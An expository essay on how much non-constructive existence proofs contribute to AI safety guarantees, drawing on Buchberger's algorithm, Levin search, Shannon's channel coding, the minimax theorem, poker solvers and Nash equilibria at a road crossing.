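# How much non-constructive existence proofs are worth for AI safety guarantees

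## What an existence proof gives and what a safety guarantee needs

An existence proof shows that at least one object with a stated property exists. The proof is constructive if it produces the object or gives a method for producing it, and non-constructive if it does neither. Most mathematicians use both kinds freely, and the difference matters only when someone needs the object itself. Research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) uses existence theorems to show, for example, that a game between AI systems has an equilibrium, that a safe control policy exists, or that some neural network is both accurate and hard to fool. The people who build or regulate AI want assurance about one particular system, and it is unclear how much an existence theorem contributes to that.

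A standard example of a non-constructive proof shows that an irrational number (one that is not a fraction of whole numbers) raised to an irrational power can be rational. The proof starts with √2 raised to the power √2. If this number is rational, the claim holds. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2 squared, which is 2, so the claim still holds. An object with the property an existence statement describes is called a witness. Here the witness is a pair of irrational numbers, and the proof narrows it down to two candidates without showing which one it is.

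There is also a constructive proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* uses √2 and the base-2 logarithm of 9, and the first raised to the second is exactly 3. The logarithm is irrational because, if it were p/q, then 2^p would equal 9^q, and an even number would equal an odd one. Rodion Kuzmin settled which of the original two candidates works in 1930, when he proved a result that makes √2 to the power √2 irrational. His proof required far deeper mathematics than the short argument above.

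### Where non-constructive existence comes from

The example rests on the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*, classical mathematicians read "there is an x with property P" as "it is contradictory that every x lacks P". Constructive mathematicians require an actual x and a proof that it has P. They accept a contradiction as proof of a negative conclusion, so they can prove that √2 is irrational by assuming it is rational and deriving an absurdity. But they don't accept that refuting a thing's non-existence proves that it exists. Hermann Weyl, a student of David Hilbert, complained that such proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location".

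Many non-constructive proofs also rely on counting or probability. If there are more objects than ways for an object to be bad, some object is good. There are 2^1,024 strings of 1,024 bits but only 2^1,024 − 1 programs shorter than 1,024 bits. Each program prints at most one string, so at least one of these strings can't be printed by any program shorter than itself. A similar count shows that fewer than one string in 1,024 compresses by more than ten bits, so nearly every string is close to incompressible. Yet no program can test strings of every length for incompressibility. If one could, a short program could run the test on all strings of some great length and print the first to pass. That program would then be a compressed description of a string that is supposed to have none.

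Fixed-point theorems guarantee that every function of a certain kind maps at least one input to itself. L.E.J. Brouwer, who later became the leading opponent of non-constructive proof, proved the most famous one, for continuous maps of a ball into itself. In one dimension, if a continuous function f maps the interval from 0 to 1 into itself, then f(x) − x is at least zero at 0 and at most zero at 1, so it equals zero somewhere in the interval. Repeatedly halving the interval and keeping the half across which the sign changes narrows down the location, and twenty halvings leave an interval shorter than a millionth. Even in this case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the constructive version of the theorem yields only a point where f(x) − x is as close to zero as one likes. In many dimensions, no sign change shows which half to keep, and finding an approximate fixed point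 is a typical problem in PPAD, a class of search problems that always have a solution and whose hardest members probably have no efficient algorithm.

### Hilbert's theorem and Buchberger's algorithm

Mathematicians can later find an algorithm for something first proved to exist non-constructively. The best-known case began in 1890 with Hilbert's basis theorem. An ideal is a collection of polynomials that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial. Hilbert proved that every ideal in finitely many variables has a finite basis, meaning a finite list of polynomials that generates all the rest. Paul Gordan, the leading expert on the problems that Hilbert's method solved, supposedly replied that this was theology and not mathematics. Because of this anecdote, Gordan is remembered as an opponent of pure existence proofs, probably unfairly. In *Algebra 1 versus Algebra 2*,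 Corfield (2007) reports that the historian Colin McLarty could trace the remark no further back than an obituary of 1914. McLarty holds that Gordan consistently supported the proof and asked only for a clearer argument.

The *Groebner Bases Bibliography* at RISC, an Austrian institute for symbolic computation, credits Gordan himself with introducing the kind of basis now named after Wolfgang Gröbner. It dates this work to 1899 and says he showed that such bases exist, again without giving an algorithm. Gröbner's student Bruno Buchberger supplied the algorithm in his 1965 doctoral thesis.

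Buchberger's algorithm first fixes an order on the terms, so that every polynomial has a leading one. It then takes two polynomials from the list, multiplies each by just enough to make their leading terms match, and subtracts. It divides the difference by the polynomials already on the list and adds any nonzero remainder to the list. Once every pair leaves remainder zero, the list is a Gröbner basis. Buchberger's central theorem is that checking these finitely many pairs is enough, although the definition of a Gröbner basis involves infinitely many cases. *The notion of a Gröbner basis* (Winkler, 2012) runs the algorithm on x²y² + y − 1 and x²y + x. The algorithm adds three polynomials to the list and halts, and the result simplifies to y − 1 and x. The only common zero of the two original polynomials is therefore x = 0 and y = 1.

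Hilbert's theorem, an old existence result, became part of the proof that Buchberger's algorithm halts. Each new remainder enlarges the ideal that the leading terms generate, and the theorem implies that no chain of ideals can grow for ever. The loop must therefore stop, but the theorem gives no estimate of when. Winkler reports that Ernst Mayr and Albert Meyer showed in 1982 that any algorithm for deciding which polynomials belong to an ideal needs, in the worst case, time doubly exponential in the number of variables. With ten variables, a quantity like 2^(2^n) is already 2^1,024. An older method, which Grete Hermann analysed in 1926, always takes that long, while Buchberger's finishes many interesting examples in reasonable time. Practitioners used it on that basis. Buchberger's own list of contributions at the Academia Europaea dates the first computer implementation to 1965 and the general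 proof of termination to 1970.

### From "a safe system exists" to "this system is safe"

A safety guarantee is a supported claim that one particular system, as deployed, meets a stated safety condition under stated assumptions. To make one, somebody has to describe the system's surroundings mathematically, write down which effects on those surroundings are acceptable, and produce evidence that others can audit, such as a proof or a proven bound on the probability of failure. In logical form the claim is "a is safe", where a names the system. An existence theorem has the form "some x is safe". Between the two lie several claims that are easy to run together:

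1. A safe system exists.
2. Some known procedure would produce one, given unlimited time.
3. Some procedure produces one at a cost that somebody can pay.
4. The training method that developers actually use produces one.
5. Somebody has verified that the system about to go into service is one.

Claim 2 looks like a formality, and for a single finite object it nearly is. If a safe program exists, then another program exists that simply prints it. The claim has content only because developers must know which procedure to run, or because they want one procedure that handles a whole family of problems. In some families existence does carry over. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, give the example of polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients. Take a collection of them such that, for each equation, the standard axioms of mathematics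 prove either that it has a whole-number solution or that it has none. Then an algorithm can settle every equation in the collection. It searches through all proofs until it meets one that decides the question, and if the answer is yes it tries whole numbers until the equation balances. (This assumes that the axioms are consistent and prove only true statements about whole numbers.)

Bastounis and colleagues prove that for certain training sets, a neural network with the lowest possible training loss exists, but no algorithm, even a randomized one, can compute that network's outputs with a success rate better than one half. The algorithms they consider can read the training data to any finite accuracy but not exactly, which is also how real computers handle real numbers. This accounts for much of the contrast with the equations, where an algorithm can check whether a candidate solution balances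 exactly. No algorithm limited to finite approximations can decide, for every real number, whether it is zero.

Claim 3 adds a limit on computing resources, and the doubly exponential worst case for polynomial ideals shows how far a known algorithm may be from a practical one. Claim 4 depends on developers' practice as much as on mathematics. A good algorithm gives no protection if developers train their systems by another method, which may be structurally unable to find the right object. For example, the same paper shows that for some classification problems, training a network whose size is fixed in advance produces one that is either inaccurate or easy to fool, although networks with neither fault exist at other sizes, which depend on the data.

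Claim 5 is odd because anyone who has verified that a given system is safe has also shown that a safe system exists, and needs no separate theorem to prove it. The existence theorem is therefore redundant at the point of deployment. Any value it has must come earlier, while people are deciding what to look for and whether to keep looking.

### Searching with a test

A property is checkable when someone can test a proposed witness for it with acceptable effort. Checkability makes a bare existence proof useful for finding a witness. If a program can list every candidate, a test correctly judges each one in finite time, and a witness exists, then even a simple generate-and-test search will eventually find one. The existence proof guarantees that this search halts. Without it, someone who has tested a million candidates without success cannot tell whether a witness is hard to find or does not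 exist.

Constructive mathematicians call this inference Markov's principle, and most of them distrust it because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the promised term may not turn up "before the end of the universe". *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) builds a theory of AI agents on the same observation. A machine with a perfect proof checker could prove any provable theorem by trying every possible proof, even if it had never studied mathematics, so in the paper's account all it has left to learn is how to find proofs faster.

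The time a blind search takes depends on the density d, the fraction of candidates that are good. Random sampling needs about 1/d trials on average. If d is 1/1,000, the average is about a thousand trials, or 17 minutes at one test per second, and 4,603 trials give a 99% chance of success. If d is 2^-300, the average is about 2 × 10^90 trials. A machine that had run a billion billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have completed roughly 4 × 10^35. Faster hardware barely helps, since a thousandfold speed-up offsets only about ten of the 300 factors of two. A bare existence proof is equally valid in both cases because it establishes only that d is greater than zero.

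Counting proofs often establish more than existence, because they usually show that most candidates are good. There may still be no way to test whether a particular candidate is good. For example, more than 999 in every 1,000 strings are within ten bits of incompressible, but no general method can confirm this for a given string. Even without a test, someone who samples at random can say that the draw is good with probability 0.999. But developers of AI systems don't sample at random. Training selects systems that score well on some measure, and a selected system may be untypical of the candidates in exactly the respect that matters.

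The rarer safe candidates are, the more accurate the test for them must also be. Suppose a test passes every safe candidate and one in a thousand unsafe ones. If one candidate in a thousand is safe, about half of those that pass are safe. If the fraction of candidates that are safe is 2^-300, practically all those that pass are unsafe, even if the test passes only one unsafe candidate in a billion. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute, so a perfect general check is impossible.

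### Levin's universal search

Blind sampling of candidates wastes computation when short programs could compute the answer. In the early 1970s Leonid Levin found a search method that exploits such programs and is, in one precise sense, the best possible. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes it. The method runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of length L bits the fraction 2^-L of the computing time. (With a suitable coding of programs, these fractions add up to no more than one.) It tests each output and stops at the first that passes. If some program of L bits solves the problem in time t, including the time for the test, the search ends after at most about 2^L × t, even if nobody knows beforehand which program that is.

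The factor 2^L does not depend on the size of the problem instance, so in the usual bookkeeping of computer science it is a mere constant and disappears. Schaul and Schmidhuber (2010), in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, can accordingly call the method asymptotically the fastest there is when nothing is known about a problem except a quick way of verifying solutions. Here is the constant for a solver that needs one second in all:

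| Length L of the solving program | Factor 2^L | Bound on the search time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 30 bits | about 1.1 × 10^9 | 34 years |
| 100 bits | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^22 years |
| 1,000 bits | about 1.1 × 10^301 | 3 × 10^293 years |

A thousand bits is 125 bytes, or about two lines of typed text. Few useful programs are that short. In *Frontier Search*, Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues call the constant "prohibitively large", which seems fair. Hutter's own algorithm reduces the multiplying factor to 5 if the solver comes with a proof of its correctness and a time bound that is quick to compute. But the exponential moves to an added constant, which grows as 2 to the length of the proof, and Hutter admits that the bounds on this constant are tremendous.

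Levin is less sure that the constants have to be enormous. *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* points out that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees yet can prove hard theorems, which suggests that some fairly universal and fairly efficient guessing method is possible. Levin also recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov at first found the optimality result too abstract. Achille and Soatto give a more definite reason for hope by showing that the greatest speed-up a universal solver can gain from past data, counted in doublings, equals the information, in bits, that the data share with the solution. If training supplied 970 of the 1,000 bits, the remaining factor would be 2^30, about a billion, which is large but no longer absurd.

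Learning can therefore overcome the search's large constant factor, but it cannot supply the test for a correct solution. Hutter notes that Levin's method needs verification because an arbitrary program can output anything, and Achille and Soatto confine their theory to tasks with a checker, a restriction they call narrow. Writing code that passes given unit tests is such a task, but being safe in every situation a deployed system will meet is not, or at least nobody has yet written down a test for it.

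### What existence is good for without an algorithm

Some uses of an existence proof need neither a search nor a test, such as refuting a claim of impossibility. For the classification problems that Bastounis and colleagues study, their existence result shows that a network can be both accurate and stable. An engineer who argues that every accurate network for these problems must be easy to fool with tiny changes to the input is therefore wrong. The proof doesn't provide a stable network, but it implies that the instability comes from the training method rather than the problem, which gives researchers a reason to work on the training method.

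An existence proof can also show that a definition is not empty. A theorem of the form "every system that meets specification S is harmless" is trivially true if no system can meet S, and a safety case that rested on it would be useless even though it contained no errors. Proving that at least one system meets S rules this out, even if nobody can exhibit that system. Constructive mathematicians would want more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a set that is merely non-empty from an inhabited one, whose members can be constructed. Gordan's bases of 1899 were known to exist, but there was no way to construct them until 1965. Still, knowing that some system can meet a specification is a respectable start for someone deciding whether it is worth years of work.

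The remaining use of an existence proof is to set a target. Suppose a proof shows that some controller fails at most once in a million hours, while the best controller anyone has built fails once in ten thousand. Engineers then know that a hundredfold improvement is possible, and they can measure each new design against the proven rate. If progress stalls at a twofold improvement, they have reason to suspect their methods before they suspect a physical limit. This works only if the proof states a failure rate, because engineers can't measure a design against "safe enough".

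## Two theorems that guided engineering: Shannon's coding theorem and von Neumann's minimax theorem

Two theorems gave engineers numerical targets of this kind long before anyone could reach them. Claude Shannon of Bell Labs proved in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) that codes exist which carry data over a noisy channel almost without error, at any transmission rate up to a definite limit. John von Neumann had proved in 1928 that every finite game between two players with exactly opposed interests has a definite value, and that each player has a strategy that secures it. Neither proof gave a practical way to find the code or the strategy. Engineers eventually found such codes for many channels and such strategies for at least one game that people play for money.

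### Channel capacity

A channel is anything that carries symbols and sometimes corrupts them, such as a radio link. Shannon considers one that carries 1,000 bits a second and flips 1% of them at random. It is tempting to say that 990 bits a second get through, but the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong. (If the channel flipped half the bits, 500 a second would still arrive correct, and the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.) The right deduction is the amount of information someone would need to point out the errors. For a channel that flips each bit with probability p, this comes to

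H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits for every bit sent. With p = 0.01 it is 0.081, which leaves 919 bits a second.

The capacity C of a channel is the highest rate that remains after this deduction, over all ways of choosing the input. For the bit-flipping channel, C = 1 − H(p). If the channel flips 11% of the bits, the two terms of H are 0.350 and 0.150, so C is almost exactly one half, and two transmitted bits can carry one bit of message. Shannon proved that some code makes errors as rare as one likes at any rate below C, but that no code does so at rates above C.

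The positive half is surprising because the obvious remedy for noise is repetition, which slows transmission. Sending every bit three times over the 11% channel and taking a majority vote cuts the rate to a third and still gets 3.4% of the bits wrong. More repetition reduces the errors further, but the rate falls towards zero. According to the theorem, a better code can almost eliminate errors while holding the rate at, say, 0.4.

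### The random-coding argument

Shannon proved this without constructing such a code. The 11% channel can illustrate his argument. With blocks of 1,000 bits and a rate of 0.4, each block carries one of 2^400 messages.

1. Give each message a codeword by tossing a coin 1,000 times. The full table of messages and codewords is the codebook, and sender and receiver each hold a copy.
2. The channel flips about 110 bits of a codeword, and more than 140 only once or twice in a thousand blocks. The receiver therefore looks for a codeword that differs from the received string in at most 140 places.
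3. Fewer than 2^585 of the 2^1,000 possible strings are that close. Every wrong codeword is a random string, so it is one of them with probability below 2^−415. There are about 2^400 wrong codewords, so the probability that any of them causes confusion is below 2^−15, or about one in 33,000.
4. Together the two kinds of failure affect at most about two blocks in a thousand. This is an average over all possible codebooks. If the average of a set of numbers is below some value, at least one of the numbers is too, so at least one codebook fails on no more than two blocks in a thousand.

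As long as the rate is below capacity, longer blocks can make both kinds of failure as rare as one likes. But at a rate of 0.6, which is above capacity, the same calculation gives 2^600 codewords, and on average more than 2^90 wrong ones are as close to the received string as the right one.

The averaging argument shows that good codebooks are common, as well as that they exist. If codebooks fail on an average of two blocks in a thousand, at most one codebook in ten can fail on twenty or more in a thousand. Shannon states the general result that almost all codes are close to ideal, so a random search would find a good one almost at once.

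But the code that such a search finds is unusable in practice, because its codebook has 2^400 entries, or about 10^120, too many to write down. Peter Elias solved this problem in 1955 by showing that linear codes do as well on average as completely random ones. A linear code of this size needs only 400 strings of 1,000 bits, about 50 kilobytes, and the encoder adds up the strings that the message picks out. Decoding was still a problem, since the straightforward method compares the received string with every codeword, which takes around 2^k steps for a message of k bits (Costello and Forney, *Channel Coding*, 2006).

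Shannon conceded that his proof shared some of the defects of a pure existence proof. He suspected that good codes are hard to describe because anything close to a random sequence is hard to construct explicitly. Incompressible strings are just as common as good codes and are also hard to construct explicitly. The information theorist Erdal Arıkan calls computing the exact error probability of a specific code a well-known intractable problem, which Shannon avoided by averaging over many codes (*On the Origin of Polar Coding*, 2015). In practice, engineers estimate this probability by sending random messages through simulated noise and counting the errors.

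### Fifty years of closing the gap

Costello and Forney measure a coding scheme by its gap to capacity, which is how much more signal power it needs than the theoretical minimum for its data rate. They give the gap in decibels (3 decibels is a factor of two). The figures below are for a channel with Gaussian noise, a good model of the radio link to a distant spacecraft.

| Scheme | Gap to capacity | Power needed, relative to the minimum |
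|---|---|---|
| No coding | 7.8 dB | 6.0 times |
| NASA standard from the 1970s | about 2.5 dB | 1.8 times |
| Turbo code, 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.17 times |
| Optimised low-density code | 0.040 dB | 1.01 times |

The last row comes from a simulation with blocks of ten million bits and about one error per million bits. The other rows are for about one error per 100,000 bits.

For the first two decades after Shannon's proof, most researchers built codes from algebra and tried to maximise the minimum number of places in which two codewords differ. This approach produced the Reed-Solomon codes that protect compact discs, but not codes that reached capacity. At a 1971 workshop in Florida, now remembered as the "coding is dead" workshop, one speaker argued that coding theorists had become a small, inbred group cut off from reality.

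By then the codes in the table's last row already existed in their basic form. Robert Gallager, a student of Elias, had proposed low-density parity-check codes in the early 1960s. A parity check requires a certain group of bits to contain an even number of ones. In Gallager's codes, each check involves only a few bits. The decoder starts with a probability for each bit, taken from the received signal. It then uses each check to revise each bit's probability based on the other bits in the group, and repeats this until the bits satisfy all the checks. The work per round grows in proportion to the block length rather than exponentially. But the codes were too complex for the electronics of the time, and researchers largely forgot them for more than thirty years.

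Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima, who came from outside the mainstream of coding theory, presented turbo codes in Geneva in 1993. The encoder processes the message twice with a simple code, the second time with the bits in scrambled order, and two decoders pass their probability estimates back and forth. Many in the audience assumed the results were off by 3 decibels. But anyone with a computer could simulate the code and compare its performance with Shannon's limit, and within a year several laboratories had confirmed the result. Researchers then rediscovered Gallager's codes and improved them by varying how many checks each bit takes part in.

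These codes came close to the limit with surprisingly little proof behind them. When Costello and Forney wrote, low-density codes had been proved to come arbitrarily close to capacity only on the erasure channel, which loses bits but never flips them. For other channels, engineers relied on simulation, supported by an analysis of very long blocks.

In *Channel polarization*, Arıkan (2008) gave a full proof for a different construction, the polar code. Consider an erasure channel that loses half the bits. To send two bits u₁ and u₂, the sender transmits their sum (0 if they are equal, 1 if they differ) and then u₂ itself. The receiver needs both transmissions to work out u₁, and both arrive with probability 1/4. Once u₁ is known, either transmission is enough to recover u₂, and at least one arrives with probability 3/4. The step therefore turns two channels of capacity 1/2 into one of capacity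 1/4 and one of capacity 3/4, which keeps the total the same. Repeating it gives channels with capacities 1/16, 7/16, 9/16 and 15/16. After many repetitions almost every channel is either nearly perfect or nearly useless, and the sender puts data only on the good ones. Encoding and decoding a block of N bits take on the order of N log N steps. For channels with two input symbols and symmetrical noise, the rate approaches capacity.

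Polar codes also drew partly on a second non-constructive proof. One early decoding method, which searches a tree of possible messages, becomes far too slow above a certain "cutoff rate". For the 11% channel, the cutoff rate is about 0.30, while the capacity is 0.50. In 1965 Mark Pinsker showed that a combination of several such decoders could work at any rate below capacity. His scheme included a randomly chosen code and was impractical for the usual reason. But in *From Sequential Decoding to Channel Polarization and Back Again*, Arıkan (2019) recounts that he learned from it that the cutoff rate was not a fundamental barrier, and then looked for a practical way past it.

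Capacity describes what codes can achieve with very long blocks, but not with short ones. Arıkan admits that polar codes perform far from optimally and gives an example with 128-bit blocks. Adding another layer of coding brought the error rate very close to the estimated rate for an average random code of that length with perfect decoding. Engineers therefore needed a second benchmark for short blocks, which other theorists had worked out by 2010.

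Shannon's theorem gave all this work a target and also showed when to stop. It proves that reliable codes exist at any rate below capacity, so engineers can improve a scheme that is 2.5 decibels short of capacity. It also proves that no code is reliable above capacity, so a scheme 0.04 decibels short can save at most another 1% of its power, which seldom justifies years of work. *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015) accordingly treats the capacity problem as "solved", in quotation marks, for simple channels between one sender and one receiver. It adds that a code people can implement is not necessarily practical.

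### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann's theorem also has two sides. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's options. Write p for the first player's mixed strategy, q for the second's, and A for the table of payoffs to the first player. The theorem is that

max over p of (min over q of pᵀAq) = min over q of (max over p of pᵀAq) = V.

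The left side is the average payoff the first player can secure even against an opponent who knows p. The middle expression is the lowest payoff the second player can hold the first to, even if the first knows q. Both equal V, the value of the game. A pair of strategies that attains it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by deviating alone.

Here is a small example. Two players, Odd and Even, each show one or two fingers at the same moment. If the total is odd, Even pays Odd that many dollars, and if it is even, Odd pays Even. Odd wins 3 in two of the four cases and loses 2 or 4 in the others, so the game looks fair. Suppose Odd shows one finger with probability p. Odd's average winnings are −2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 5p if Even shows one finger, and 3p − 4(1 − p) = 7p − 4 if Even shows two. Odd wants the largest V that satisfies

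V ≤ 3 − 5p, V ≤ 7p − 4 and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, and standard software solves very large ones. Here the first bound falls as p grows and the second rises, so the best point is where they meet, at p = 7/12 and V = 1/12. Odd wins about eight cents a round on average. Solving Even's problem gives the same numbers. If Even shows one finger with probability 7/12, Odd can't average more than 1/12 with any strategy. Each strategy proves that the other cannot be improved, and anyone can check both by substitution without trusting the person or program that found them.

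### Regret and exploitability

Poker is too large to solve from a payoff table, which would need a row for every complete plan of play. Programs use regret minimisation instead. After each round, a player calculates how much more each option would have earned than the strategy they used. The running total of these differences is the option's regret. In the next round, the player picks options with probabilities proportional to their positive regrets.

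Suppose Odd and Even both start by choosing one or two fingers with equal probability. Odd averages zero, but would have averaged +0.50 with one finger and −0.50 with two, so Odd is certain to show one finger next. By the same calculation, Even switches to two fingers, loses 3, and now has a large regret for not showing one. The players keep switching in response to each other, while each player's probability of showing one finger, averaged over all rounds, approaches 7/12.

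The average strategies approach equilibrium because both players' regret shrinks. Suppose that after many rounds neither player's regret exceeds ε per round, and that Odd has won an average of u per round. Then Odd's best reply to Even's average strategy earns at most u + ε, and Even's best reply to Odd's average strategy holds Odd to no less than u − ε. The two average strategies are therefore within 2ε of an equilibrium. Under the matching rule, ε falls to zero roughly as one over the square root of the number of rounds. This gives another proof of the minimax theorem, along with an algorithm for approximating an equilibrium.

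A strategy's exploitability is how much more a best-responding opponent can win against it than against perfect play. If Odd shows one or two fingers with equal probability, Even can always show two and win 50 cents a round on average. Even would lose eight cents a round against perfect play, so the strategy's exploitability is about 58 cents. Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, adds up this quantity for both players, and the sum is zero exactly at an equilibrium. The value V appears twice in the sum with opposite signs and cancels, so we can measure how far a pair of strategies is from the optimum without knowing the optimum.

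### Poker with two players and with six

Counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, applies the regret rule separately at every decision point of a game with hidden cards. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta used a faster variant, CFR+, to solve heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They aimed for a strategy whose exploitability was too small to notice in a lifetime of play, and reached 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. A perfect opponent who played 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day over 70 years would play about 61 million hands and could expect to win about 60,000 big blinds, which is not quite enough to rule out luck with 95% confidence.

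This result comes close to a full safety guarantee. It concerns one particular strategy, states a condition, and rests on evidence that others can recompute. Its assumptions are easy to accept because the rules of poker completely describe the strategy's environment.

This protection is lost with more than two players. A single opponent's mistakes against an equilibrium strategy can only help the player using it, but with two opponents, a mistake by one may move money from the equilibrium player to the other opponent. And if each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the combination may not be an equilibrium.

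In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus played 10,000 hands of six-player no-limit hold'em against groups of five professionals and won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. The result is good evidence of how Pluribus performed against those opponents over those hands, although the margin is only about two standard errors. It puts no limit on how much a cleverer opponent, or two opponents working together, could win from the program.

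### Different solvers, different equilibria

Even with two players, the guarantee covers only the game's value. Many games have multiple equilibria that are equally good against a perfect opponent but prescribe different behaviour. Leal ran standard solvers on six small games whose equilibria are known exactly. In one, the three-card game Kuhn poker, the equilibria differ in how often the first player bluffs. CFR+ settled on a bluffing frequency of 6.8%, while Regularised Nash Dynamics, the method behind the game-playing program DeepNash, settled on 18%. This method keeps pulling the strategy towards a reference strategy and uses the final strategy, whereas CFR+ uses an average over iterations.

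The solvers are deterministic, so chance did not cause this difference. More computing did not remove it either. In one game, a hundredfold increase moved CFR+ further from the other method's answer. Leal then generated 180 random games. In the 162 where both methods converged, Regularised Nash Dynamics always found the most random equilibrium available, while CFR+ found a less random one in 94%. Regularised Nash Dynamics does this reliably only when the reference strategy starts out uniform. With other starting points, its bluffing frequency in Kuhn poker ranged from 8% to 18%, and every resulting strategy was an exact equilibrium.

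Against flawed opponents, the two methods' strategies for Kuhn poker differed by at most 0.018 per hand, and in the simpler games by less than 0.008. Leal considers this modest, but the first player's expected loss in Kuhn poker is only 1/18, or 0.056, so the largest difference is about a third of that loss. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because Leal counts a solver as converged once its exploitability is below 0.02, which is about the size of the effect. The study also includes only one sequential game. Whatever the exact numbers, two systems can meet the same specification, with equally good proofs, and still behave differently where the specification doesn't constrain them, so anyone who cares about the difference has to specify which behaviour they want.

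### A measurable gap, and the problem of hindsight

In both fields, people could measure how far their best candidate was from the optimum, with little enough computation to test many candidates. But a simulation finds only failures that are common enough to turn up. Turbo codes, for instance, improve rapidly as the signal gets stronger until they make about one error per 100,000 bits. After that they improve much more slowly because some codewords are too alike, and a short simulation would miss this "error floor". As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, so a bound of one in a billion takes three billion trials. An exploitability calculation doesn't miss rare failures, because it covers every possible reply, but it requires a pass through the entire game, and no-limit poker with realistic stakes is too large for that.

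Both fields also had an accurate mathematical model of their environment. Costello and Forney explain that deep-space missions were the first to use the most powerful codes partly because the only noise there is Gaussian noise in the receiver, exactly as in the model. Few AI systems will operate in such a simple environment.

One can reasonably suspect hindsight in the choice of these two theorems, which are famous partly because engineers eventually reached the optimum. Two successes cannot show that existence theorems usually lead to algorithms. Some of the history supports this suspicion. In 1990, 42 years after Shannon's theorem, there was still no practical code near capacity. Gallager's codes had been neglected despite the theorem, and the field was gloomy in 1971 even though the gap to capacity showed that there was still plenty to gain. Berrou, a professor of circuit design, got the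 idea for turbo codes while studying a decoder that Glavieux had suggested building in silicon. Joachim Hagenauer had described such decoders as amplifiers of the signal relative to the noise, and Berrou wondered whether repeating the decoding would amplify it further. Costello and Forney also estimate that the technology of their day was about a million times faster than that of 1971.

A better test is to compare theorems that looked alike at the start. In 1950 John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, including games in which the players' interests are only partly opposed. *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)*, by Farina, explains that computing one is equivalent to computing a Brouwer fixed point, and nobody has an efficient algorithm for either. Nobody could have told from the two theorems' statements alone that von Neumann's would lead to a fast method and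 Nash's would not. The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that an existence proof predicts an efficient algorithm, but it is weaker against the claim that such a proof gives engineers a target. An engineer in 1949 could calculate the capacity of the 11% channel, compare it with the rate and errors of threefold repetition, and see how much room there was for improvement, and the comparison would have been just as correct if nobody had ever invented turbo codes.

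## Nash's theorem: every finite game has an equilibrium, but finding one may be intractable

Many encounters between AI systems are not zero-sum. Two self-driving cars at a crossing, for example, both lose if they collide. Anyone who argues that self-interested agents will behave in some way "at equilibrium" in such a game relies on Nash's theorem, because without it the game might have no equilibrium.

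### Nash's proof

Suppose two cars arrive at a crossing at the same moment, and each can go or wait. A car that goes while the other waits gains 1, and a car that waits gets 0. If both go, they crash and each loses 9. When the other car goes with probability p, going earns (1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p on average.

Nash's proof turns the search for an equilibrium into a search for a fixed point. Take any choice of mixed strategies, one per player. For each player i and action a, let x(i,a) be the probability that i plays a. Let g(i,a) be what i would gain by switching to a for certain while the others stay put, or zero if the switch would not help. Then shift probability towards the actions with positive gains:

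new x(i,a) = (x(i,a) + g(i,a)) / (1 + sum over all b of g(i,b)).

The division makes each player's probabilities add up to 1 again. If each car goes with probability 1/2, going earns −4 and waiting earns 0, so each car averages −2 and would gain 2 by waiting. The rule cuts the probability of going from 1/2 to 1/6. Applying the rule again lowers it to 0.15.

The rule is continuous and maps the set of all mixed-strategy choices into itself. That set is closed, bounded and convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it), so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. Any fixed point is an equilibrium because every player uses at least one action that earns no more than the player's average, since the actions a player uses can't all be above average. The gain for that action is zero, so the rule only divides its probability by 1 plus the player's total gains. At a fixed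 point that probability stays the same, so the total must be zero, and no switch helps that player.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that Nash's argument starts from a rule for changing strategies, now called the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic, and that this dynamic can cycle. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the rule has a fixed point but doesn't locate it, and applying the rule repeatedly need not lead to it.

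### Several equilibria at one crossing

The crossing has three equilibria. In the first, one car always goes and the other always waits. In the second, they swap roles. In the third, each car goes with probability 1/10, so they crash in 1% of their meetings. At that probability, going and waiting are equally good for each car. The claim "the cars never crash at equilibrium" is therefore true only of the first two equilibria.

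Designers who avoid the third equilibrium can still cause crashes. If each programs its car for the equilibrium in which that car goes first, both cars go and they crash every time. If identical cars start with the same probability of going and both follow Nash's rule, their probabilities always stay equal, so they can never reach an equilibrium in which one goes and the other waits. Starting from 1/2, they approach the third equilibrium, which includes crashes.

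The cars also crash more often before they reach equilibrium. When each car goes with probability 0.15, it could gain only 0.075 by switching to waiting. This is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.075, because no player can gain more than ε by deviating. But the cars crash in 2.25% of meetings, more than twice the rate at the exact equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) states that an ε-equilibrium need not even be close to an exact one. A safety claim proved for exact equilibria therefore needs a further argument before it covers approximate ones.

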